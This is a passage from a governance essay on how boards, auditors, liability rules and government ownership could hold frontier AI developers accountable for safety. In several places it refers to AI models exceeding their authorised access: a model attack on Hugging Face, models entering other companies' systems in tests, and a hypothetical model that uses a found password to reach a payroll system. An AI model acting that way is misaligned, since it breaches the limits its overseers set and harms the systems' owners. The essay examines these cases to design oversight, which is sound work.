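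Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, directed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined OpenAI's board. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation's board since the October 2025 restructuring, and Kolter attends the operating company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the committee in September 2026, and the Foundation also made him an observer on the company's board.

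This gives both men some distance from the company's decisions, which most Foundation directors lack because they also sit on the company's board. But it also leaves the two AI safety specialists without a vote when the company's board decides about a model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

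KSL reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing disclosed a safety and risk committee with two members. They are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The drug industry has long experience of holding back products until trials are complete, but neither man is known for AI safety research. A committee of two also has no majority if its members disagree.

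| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Kolter (chair), Christiano and other Foundation directors | Narasimhan and Liddell |
| Independence | Kolter and Christiano have no vote on the company's board; Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Neither member is an Anthropic executive or co-founder |
| Powers | Can review decisions and demand reports; the board can reverse a decision | Not publicly described |
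| What it must receive | Access to safety processes, and any report it requires | Not publicly described; an earlier policy sent reports on models' capabilities and safeguards to the full board |
| Publicly recorded use of its powers | None known | None known |

OpenAI paused training several times in 2026 and cancelled a release, but its public accounts do not make clear whether the committee ordered those steps, approved them or learned of them afterwards.

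The staff who inform the committee have also changed. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for both research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company builds models. It also means that the executive who passes on safety concerns shares responsibility for the research that causes them. To prevent this, the European code of practice calls for an executive outside research to monitor risk.

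OpenAI also disputes a Financial Times report that in July it disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. The company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How 12 developers' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

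OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% for oversight by a board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The researchers counted three companies as having board-level committee oversight, but they also wrote that Anthropic had no designated risk committee, which leaves two on a strict count.

Anthropic nevertheless scored highest on governance overall, at 49%. OpenAI scored 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Anthropic earned credit for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for having an executive in charge of its safety policy, and for letting staff report violations anonymously.

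Stelling and colleagues scored promises in public documents, so a company with a good committee and a vague framework would score badly. They also measured whether a commitment was present, not its quality. OpenAI's 90% is therefore evidence that it described its committee well, and the Hugging Face attack happened while that committee was in place.

Anthropic's new committee fills the gap that most lowered its score for board oversight, though a new score would depend on whether Anthropic's framework described the committee's role. In 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The researchers noted that Anthropic explained that change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without clear justification. OpenAI's score is based on a description of a committee of OpenAI's own board, which no longer matches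 the Foundation's structure.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's risk management works. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to senior management.

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, bases his proposal on the Three Lines Model, which is common in banking. The first line is the research and product teams, who manage the risks they create. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which can judge the work of the other two because it does neither job. If the chief risk officer told directors that a model had passed its tests, the head of audit could tell them that the tests left out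 an important ability.

Developers need internal auditors, he argues, partly because the people who test a model are often the people who want to release it. Auditors could ask how staff chose the tests, sit in on discussions of worrying results, and interview employees to find out whether they follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality. They could also protect whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager threatened to fire her could take her concern to the auditors, who could pass it to directors without revealing company secrets to outsiders.

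Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has several limits. Auditors slow people down, and he thinks they might have added weeks or months to the half-year that OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and nobody has established a method for combining the two. In studies of other industries, companies with internal audit tend to have stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but careful companies may be more likely to invest in internal audit in the first place.

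Influence from management is the most serious of these limits, because it would give directors false confidence. A board can reduce that influence by deciding itself who leads the audit team, what that person earns and when to dismiss them. The internal team that the White House accord requires could do much of the auditing if it had the same protection.

### Outside auditors and evaluators inside the company

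An outside auditor works for a separate firm and usually checks the company against a set standard at intervals. The auditor depends less on managers' goodwill but sees less of the company's daily work. The standard also limits what the audit can find. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues found that these covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures kept the risk low enough.

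Embedded evaluators are outsiders with continuing access to a developer's models, staff or records. They can test a model before release and examine how the company responds to a bad result. On 12 September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving such evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But the company controls this access, and the evaluators may report to managers rather than directors unless their agreement requires otherwise. None of the 12 frameworks contained a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

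A dispute that began within weeks of Altman's promise shows how fragile such access can be. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it still supported outside evaluation. KJZZ reports that the three believe their dismissal has made former colleagues more cautious. Internal auditors could give such employees a way to reach the board without talking to outsiders.

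### From an engineer to the board

Suppose a developer organised like OpenAI tells a model to attack one practice server. The model finds a password and uses it to enter the payroll system, which is outside the scope of the test. An engineer notices ten days before the planned release.

| Who has the report | How it can be lost | Record of who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | She treats the log-in as a quirk of the test | Test logs and her notes |
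| Incident team | It changes the password and closes the case as a security fault | Incident ticket with names and times |
| Head of safety | He decides that the release date matters more | Emails and replies |
| Internal safety advisory group | Executives decide without consulting it | The group's report and recommendation, or their absence |
| Chief executive | She accepts the risk and describes the problem as solved | Signed release decision |
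| Board safety committee | It receives one line in a quarterly summary | Committee papers and minutes |
| Full board | The committee's chair reports "no major concerns" | Board papers and minutes |

The second row resembles a mistake OpenAI made. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood that attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models using methods their developers did not intend. Changing a password would fix the payroll system, but the model would be just as likely to use the next password it found. The third row resembles the reported reply to the two employees' emails. OpenAI's framework permits the shortcut in the fourth row.

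As with the Hugging Face attack, the directors' liability would depend on what they were told. If the committee received the engineer's full account and let the release go ahead without discussion, its members would be much more exposed to liability than directors who heard only that there were no major concerns.

Shareholders can usually inspect only the papers and minutes in the last two rows. These might show that the board heard nothing, but not who stopped the report. An investigator would need the ticket and the emails to find that out.

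Whenever a model enters a system outside its authorised scope, a company could require that the engineer's original report go to the safety committee within two days and that the model's release wait for the committee's written answer. This would make the report much harder to lose. Internal auditors could check closed incident tickets each month for cases that staff had misclassified. The rule would produce some false alarms, and the company would have to define "authorised scope" before each test.

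### Does a committee shield the rest of the board?

Critics can argue that a safety committee gives the other directors an excuse for approving a dangerous release, because Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report. Courts judge each director separately, so the directors who knew most would carry most of the legal risk.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends dividing AI oversight among existing committees. For example, the risk committee would examine controls, and the audit committee would check whether the company's public statements were accurate. That suits a bank or retailer that uses AI for many purposes, but at a frontier developer it could leave no group of directors with a full view of a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies they studied already divided responsibility for their frameworks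 among several roles.

The objection is a reason to limit what a board delegates to a safety committee, but not to abolish the committee. The lack of such a committee helped the shareholders in the first Boeing case. Relying on a committee protects directors only if they do so in good faith. A director who knew that the committee never met, or that managers were withholding test results from it, would not be protected.

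A board could have its committee investigate but reserve decisions on the most dangerous releases for the full board. Every director would read the committee's written findings before voting on such a release, and the minutes would record each vote. This would take longer, and some directors would be voting on evidence they only partly understood, but no director could claim that someone else had made the decision. At OpenAI, where the committee belongs to the Foundation, the operating company's directors would also need to receive the committee's findings and hold their own recorded vote.

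## Personal liability and penalties for directors

A recorded vote shows which directors approved a dangerous release, but the company or its insurers would usually pay for the consequences rather than the directors themselves.

### Who pays when someone sues a director

A company indemnifies a director when it pays her legal costs and, in some cases, the damages she owes. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute permits this if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was serving the company's interests, or at least not opposing them. When an outsider sues her, the company can pay for her defence and for any settlement or judgment. In a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, the company can normally pay only her legal expenses, because it would otherwise be paying damages to itself.

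Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, part of which covers directors directly when the company cannot pay for them, as insurers did in the first Boeing settlement. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, so directors who settle first keep their coverage. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's public policy does not stop directors from insuring even against fraud. Insurance may therefore still cover a director who loses the protection of an exculpation clause because she acted in bad faith.

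In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found 13 cases over 25 years in which outside directors (those not employed by the company) of American public companies paid damages or legal fees from their own pockets. Only one case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, went to trial before the directors paid, and most involved alleged failures of oversight. After the accounting frauds at WorldCom and Enron, twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million, about $2 million each, and Enron's outside directors paid $14.5 million. There was no evidence that any of them knowingly took part in the fraud. The lead investors had insisted on personal payments, partly to warn other boards.

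A well-insured outside director risks having to pay personally mainly in what Black and colleagues call a "perfect storm". The company must be insolvent, with likely damages that exceed its insurance. The case must include either a large claim over a false registration statement or an unusually strong claim of securities fraud, and the people most at fault must be rich enough to be worth pursuing. In other cases, the harm to directors from a lawsuit is mostly lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputation. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a condensed version of this work for finance scholars, finds that directors in other countries also rarely pay, although the law differs greatly.

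The count is twenty years old and leaves out insider trading. It is also weak evidence about founders, who run their companies and have far more money than a typical outside director. But current legal advice is similar. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, write that American directors and officers are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they were directly involved or completely neglected their supervisory duties.

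An AI catastrophe could cause the insolvency that the perfect storm requires. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Directors would then be most exposed after the largest disasters, when their own money would cover almost none of the harm.

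### Insurance that excludes AI

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from directors' liability policies. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion in 2025. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It also bars claims over statements about AI, violations of AI laws, and demands to investigate AI risks, according to the insurance law blog Policyholder Pulse. A frontier AI developer with this exclusion would lose nearly all of its directors' cover, since almost any claim against them would arise from developing AI.

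Accounts differ on how far such exclusions have spread. The law firm Lathrop GPM says many insurers are adopting them, particularly in management policies. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers might still be deciding and that customers could resist at renewal. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow their cover quietly by changing definitions. Jones Day (2026) describes a separate form that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover a company's liability for injuring others rather than its directors' breaches of duty. Munich Re and the start-up Armilla sell policies written for AI, so a developer may be able to buy back some protection.

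If insurers excluded AI-related claims from directors' liability policies, a solvent company could still indemnify directors against suits by outsiders. It could not reimburse them for settling a derivative suit, so the exclusion would have its greatest effect on claims that directors failed to oversee safety. Insurers might therefore create a personal penalty that no legislature had chosen.

### False safety claims in a registration statement

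When a developer sells shares to the public, its directors can be liable under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Investors can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove intent, and they usually do not have to prove that they read the document. The officers who signed it can be liable, as can everyone who was a director when it was filed, even if they did not sign.

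Directors have a diligence defence that the company lacks. To use it for a statement not backed by an expert such as an auditor, a director must show that she investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held a director of a bowling alley builder liable because he had relied on colleagues' assurances without checking them, even though he had joined the board only weeks before the offering.

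If a prospectus claimed that outside experts test every model before release, a director could ask for a list of models and the report on each. If a report was missing and she never asked, her defence would probably fail. A statement such as "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is harder to attack because it is an opinion. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), investors can still sue over an opinion if the company did not hold it, or misled them by leaving out facts such as its own testers' finding that the safeguards had failed.

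Anthropic's prospectus contains many warnings that would help its directors defend against claims that investors were misled. The company says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. thezvi thinks the filing downplays the danger "quite a lot", but investors would find it difficult to bring a claim about emphasis when the document mentions existential risk. A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. CBS News reports that the filing warns that models could gain access to other companies' systems, and Anthropic's models had already done so during tests. But Anthropic had announced those breaches in July, so investors would struggle to show that it had hidden them.

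A lawsuit over safety can also fail before a judge considers the directors' diligence. Investors sued the online retailer Coupang and some of its directors over the registration statement for its 2021 offering, partly because the statement described good labour relations despite reported workplace safety violations. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Securities Fraud Claims Against E-Commerce Company* (2025) explains that the judge treated the section 11 claims as allegations of fraud, required more detailed facts, and dismissed the case.

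Section 11 caps the purchase price used to calculate damages at the offering price. Anthropic sold shares at $83, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50. If a false safety claim were exposed and the shares fell to $50, someone who had bought at the opening price could recover at most $33 a share. Across the 980 million shares in the offering, damages could reach about $32 billion. Anthropic would be a defendant too and has enough cash to pay, so its directors would probably pay nothing.

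The rule does not cover private sales, such as the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic planned to sell to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. It also does not yet apply to OpenAI's directors, because the company does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX's ban on class actions appears to cover claims under the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), so few investors other than large funds would find it worth suing SpaceX's directors.

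### Officers who take part themselves

Outsiders can sue an officer who personally commits or directs a wrong. In June 2026 more than 100 authors sued Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Benjamin Mann for copyright infringement. According to their lawyers' press release, EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), Mann downloaded at least five million pirated books himself and Amodei authorised the strategy. These allegations are unproven and do not concern safety. A similar claim over a cyberattack would need evidence that an executive ordered or joined in the conduct, which is much harder to find when agents acted without instructions. China's company law goes further and can make directors liable to outsiders for gross negligence.

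### Penalties in other fields

Banks, food companies and listed companies already face rules that penalise individuals. The table gives the main features of five of them.

| Model | Trigger | Fault required | Penalty | What would have to change for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | A chief executive or finance chief certifies a defective financial report | Knowledge, for a criminal penalty | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful | Add a certificate about safety tests and controls |
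| Responsible corporate officer doctrine, *United States v. Park* (1975) | The company breaks food and drug law | Power to prevent the violation and failure to use it; no knowledge needed | A fine and up to a year in prison for a first offence | Create a criminal offence of breaking AI safety law |
| UK senior managers regime (2016) | A financial firm breaks a rule in the manager's area | Failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine, suspension or ban | Give an AI regulator power to approve and sanction executives |
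| Disqualification | In the US, securities fraud; in the UK, mostly misconduct at an insolvent company | Unfitness to serve | In the US, a ban from listed companies, sometimes for life; in the UK, a ban of 2 to 15 years | Make serious safety violations a ground, and include private companies in the US |
| Recovery of pay at US listed companies (2023) | A correction to the company's accounts | None | Repayment of excess bonuses from the previous three years | Make a safety failure a trigger |

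Prosecutors have seldom won contested cases over Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the provision. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five former finance chiefs testified against him. The certificates probably have a larger effect on everyday practice, since executives who must sign often ask subordinates to sign too, which leaves a record of who vouched for what. An AI certificate could have the same effect if the chief executive had to state that the company had run every test promised in its framework. She should not have to certify that a model is safe, because nobody can yet know that.

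John Park was president of Acme Markets, a large grocery chain, when inspectors repeatedly found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to correct the problem, though executives who were powerless to prevent a violation have a defence. Park was fined $250, but later penalties have been heavier. Three executives of the drug maker Purdue paid $34.5 million in 2007 over the marketing of OxyContin, and two egg producers were sentenced to three months in prison in 2015 after a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors still bring few such cases, perhaps because convicting someone who did not know of the offence can seem unfair.

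In Britain, a regulator must approve a bank's senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, under these rules, they fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. Under similar rules, an executive at an AI developer who accepted a test team's assurance about a model without checking it enough could be judged the same way. Such penalties have been rare, so much of the regime's value depends on assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong.

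Regulators in the United States and Britain can disqualify directors. The SEC obtained orders barring 124 people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies in its 2024 financial year. In 2018 Elon Musk agreed to give up Tesla's chairmanship for three years and pay $20 million after the SEC accused him of misleading investors about taking the company private. He remained chief executive, so the penalty did little to reduce his power. Britain disqualifies roughly a thousand directors a year, mostly from small companies.

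Recovering pay from executives would require less new law than the other penalties. The SEC recovered $2.8 million from Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud. The 2023 rules forbid companies from indemnifying executives for pay they must return, but they cover only pay tied to financial results, so they would not cover a bonus for launching a model on time. A developer's board could close this gap itself by requiring executives, in their contracts, to return such a bonus if the company skipped a promised test.

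### Proposals for frontier developers

California nearly adopted a form of certification in 2024. An early version of SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, would have required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the criminal penalties but kept a compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which he signed into law a year later, did not include the signature requirement.

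In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest a different kind of certification, in which a federal body would certify a company's safety practices. They take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry can owe for an accident. A similar limit for AI would reward developers that documented their risks and decisions thoroughly. Kierans and colleagues concede that capping liability would not limit the damage itself. The cap would also lower the cost of a disaster for the company without penalizing the executive who caused it.

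### Would personal penalties make AI safer?

The case for personal penalties depends on directors having too little to lose now. The record of 13 cases supports the view that they have too little money at risk. But a fine large enough to deter a professor on a board would matter little to a founder. Amodei's 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a $1 million fine would take 0.005% of that. A ban from the industry or a prison sentence would matter more to him.

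A penalty is useful only if the person punished could have prevented the failure. Scapegoating is a serious danger because an outside director may never have heard of a problem, and a head of safety may have lacked the authority to stop a launch. Assigning responsibilities in writing, as British banks do, reduces this danger if the assignments match who actually holds power. If a company's founder makes the final decision on releases, the founder should be named as responsible for them.

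Fear of punishment could also make people hide information. Directors who can be punished for ignoring a warning have a reason to avoid receiving it, and engineers may stop writing down their concerns. A requirement to take reasonable steps would address part of this problem, since a director who avoided reports would be in breach. Protecting people who report problems would address more of it. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system. An AI law could likewise protect an engineer who reported a model's escape, and penalise a manager who suppressed the report.

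Personal liability might deter able people from joining boards. Black and colleagues found that fear of liability had long been a leading reason for candidates to decline, but the fear was much greater than the risk, so this history is a poor guide to what would happen if the risk became real. In a separate policy article, they argue that near-zero personal liability is justifiable, and note that market and political forces have repeatedly restored it after a threat, as with Delaware's exculpation law. A penalty would probably last only if companies could not pay it for the director. Britain already forbids financial firms from paying fines that its conduct regulator imposes on their staff.

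The hardest objection to answer is that courts would judge directors with hindsight. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, shareholders sued former executives of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, for failing to act on 2008 estimates that a very large tsunami could strike. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, then nearly $100 billion. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2025, finding that the evidence had not made such a tsunami foreseeable enough to require them to stop the plant. Warnings about AI rest on thinner evidence than the history of earthquakes, so judges would probably disagree about them at least as often.

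These objections do not apply equally to every penalty. A court does not need to ask whether a catastrophe was foreseeable to decide whether an executive signed a false certificate, concealed a report or skipped a legally required test. Such conduct can also be punished before anyone is hurt, which matters if the eventual harm could be so large that punishment afterwards would be useless. There is a much weaker case for punishing directors who heard the evidence and made a lawful decision that turned out badly.

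### From the manager to the company

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects the law to move away from personal fault in the long run. Companies have traditionally been liable because a person working for them did something wrong. As AI systems act more independently, it becomes harder to find a person who intended or could have foreseen the harm. Petrin would therefore ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some American courts already combine what several employees knew or did and attribute it to the company.

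In two early lawsuits over AI chatbots, a tribunal and a court looked at what the organisations had done. The tribunal, in British Columbia, held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot, without asking whether the chatbot had done wrong. In a case about a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge let claims proceed against the chatbot's maker and Google because releasing the product had allegedly created a foreseeable risk.

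Petrin thinks managers should become stewards who ensure that suitable systems and controls exist. Their own contribution to each decision would matter much less, and he questions whether their personal liability will remain relevant at all. He presents this as both a forecast and a recommendation, and accepts that AI has not yet transformed directors' duties. But in a 2026 Australian judgment he discusses, the court warned directors against using AI summaries instead of carefully reading board papers, and held that technology "cannot displace judgment".

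Petrin's approach would help victims, who could sue a company without first finding a guilty employee. It gives less reason to drop personal fault in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff chose to continue the tests after earlier warnings. Petrin thinks cases where nobody can be held responsible are likely to be rare, because most harm can be traced to failures in design, testing or supervision.

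Making only the company liable would also let a controlling founder bear just part of the loss from a reckless decision. A legislature could hold both the company and its executives accountable. The company would owe compensation whenever its systems fell below the standard, and a named executive would face a penalty if she had not taken reasonable steps to put adequate systems in place. British banking law already applies a similar test to senior managers.

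## When the developer's own government is an owner

British banking penalties work partly because the regulator gains nothing when a bank's share price rises. But when a government owns shares in an AI developer, its safety decisions change the value of its own investment. The US government has become a frequent investor in private companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* adds that 22 of the 41 deals were still at the announcement stage. No frontier AI developer appears to be among the 41, but governments can also influence a company without owning shares in it.

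### Four kinds of government influence

| Position | Example | Who can direct the board | Whom a claimant can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Intel, about 10% | Not the government, which votes with the board on most matters | Intel's directors; the government owes no controller's duties at this size |
| Golden share | U.S. Steel | The parent company, Nippon Steel, subject to the US president's veto over listed decisions | The directors; the government is largely immune |
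| Majority ownership | The insurer AIG, 79.9% from 2008 | The government, or trustees it appoints | The directors; the government only on limited grounds |
| Contracts and licences | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company, though the government can make refusal expensive | The agency, usually for a court order rather than damages |

In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel, mostly by turning federal grants into shares. It took no board seat and no right to inside information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The promise limits the government's power, but it also helps the directors, who now start contested votes on those matters with about a tenth of the shares on their side. Calling the stake "passive" may understate the government's influence. CBS News recounts that Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief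 executive, Lip-Bu Tan, days before announcing the deal.

A golden share gives a government a veto over named company decisions, whatever its economic stake. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, in return for approving the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel. The president can name one director and block decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing certain plants. Three months later, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. Officials reportedly warned that Trump would use the veto, and the company dropped the plan. A golden share in an AI developer could let a government stop the company from publishing a model's weights. It would be much less useful for making the board improve the company's tests, because a veto can only block decisions.

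### Washington's disputes with Anthropic

The US government is not known to own any of Anthropic, but in 2026 it tried to dictate how the company sold one model and forced it to withdraw two others.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, used Anthropic's Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two because it did not think Claude was safe for such work. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act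 to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

When Anthropic refused, the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. In August the California court held that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, although the department was free to choose another supplier.

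A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September on a parallel designation under another statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might not work when needed (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. The designation the court upheld remains in force despite the California ruling (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

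On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree.

If the September ruling stands, a board that insists on a safety limit risks losing its company's defence business. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Delaware law would probably protect Anthropic's directors whether they refused the demand or gave in, provided they were informed and had no conflict of interest. Government pressure could therefore determine a model's safeguards without anyone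 breaching a fiduciary duty.

In the dispute over releases, by contrast, the government demanded more caution than the company thought necessary. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that it concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon, which is also an Anthropic shareholder.

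The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols and releases for "future models", according to a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government gained a continuing role in Anthropic's releases without buying shares or passing a law. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. That is understandable, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. A developer challenging one in court would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims.

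### The proposal to give the government 5%

Sam Altman first raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he had proposed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, with other leading American developers contributing the same proportion.

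Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* reports that the shares would go into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5% and says companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident. Whether the shares would carry votes, and who would cast them, matters more for accountability than the percentage, but public reports do not specify either.

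| Company | Known position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed the arrangement |
| Anthropic | Had not discussed a stake with the administration by July, according to an unnamed source |
| Google and Meta | Named as possible contributors; no public commitment |
| SpaceX's xAI business | Named by Trump in June as a possible investment; no known position |

The Anthropic row relies on Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, and the xAI row on Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Both are weak sources. Tech Times reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further than Altman, so the idea has some support on the left as well as from Trump.

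As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to have agreed to hand over shares. The plan might need an act of Congress. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, are preparing to investigate the stakes the government already holds.

### Shareholder, regulator and customer at once

Suppose a government owns 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion. The government's safety agency is considering a six-month ban on a model that has escaped from tests. It expects the ban to cut the company's value by 20%, a paper loss of $10 billion for the government. The agency also estimates a 2% chance that the model will cause an accident costing the public $2 trillion, an expected cost of $40 billion.

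An agency that cared only about public money would impose the ban. But if the government owned 80% of the company, the ban would cost it $160 billion, and the same agency would allow the model's release even though the danger to the public would be the same. In practice, the temptation to allow the release could be even stronger, because the fall in the share price would be visible the next morning, while nobody would see the accident that the ban prevented.

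Supporters of Altman's plan could argue that the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so another 5% would hardly change its incentives. This is a good argument for a small stake, but unlike a tax on all profitable companies, a stake lets the government gain from the success of particular ones. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce favouritism among them, but the government would still profit from rules that kept out new companies or cheaper open models.

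Suppose the military has also ordered the model. The ban would delay a defence programme, and officials might press for an exemption. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted by the Cato Institute, raised a related problem. If the Pentagon owns part of one supplier and a competitor offers a better price, it is unclear who should get the contract.

The government would also learn of safety incidents before other investors did. Trump said in November that he would have liked a stake in Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading, according to CBS News. A government that received confidential reports of a model's escape would face the same accusations if it then sold shares in the developer. Holding the shares in a fund that could not trade on such reports would avoid this, but the government would still have a financial reason to withhold bad news.

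### Why a controller's duties may not bind a government

Under Delaware's statute, a 5% or 10% stake is too small to make a government a controlling shareholder, and regulatory power does not count as control.

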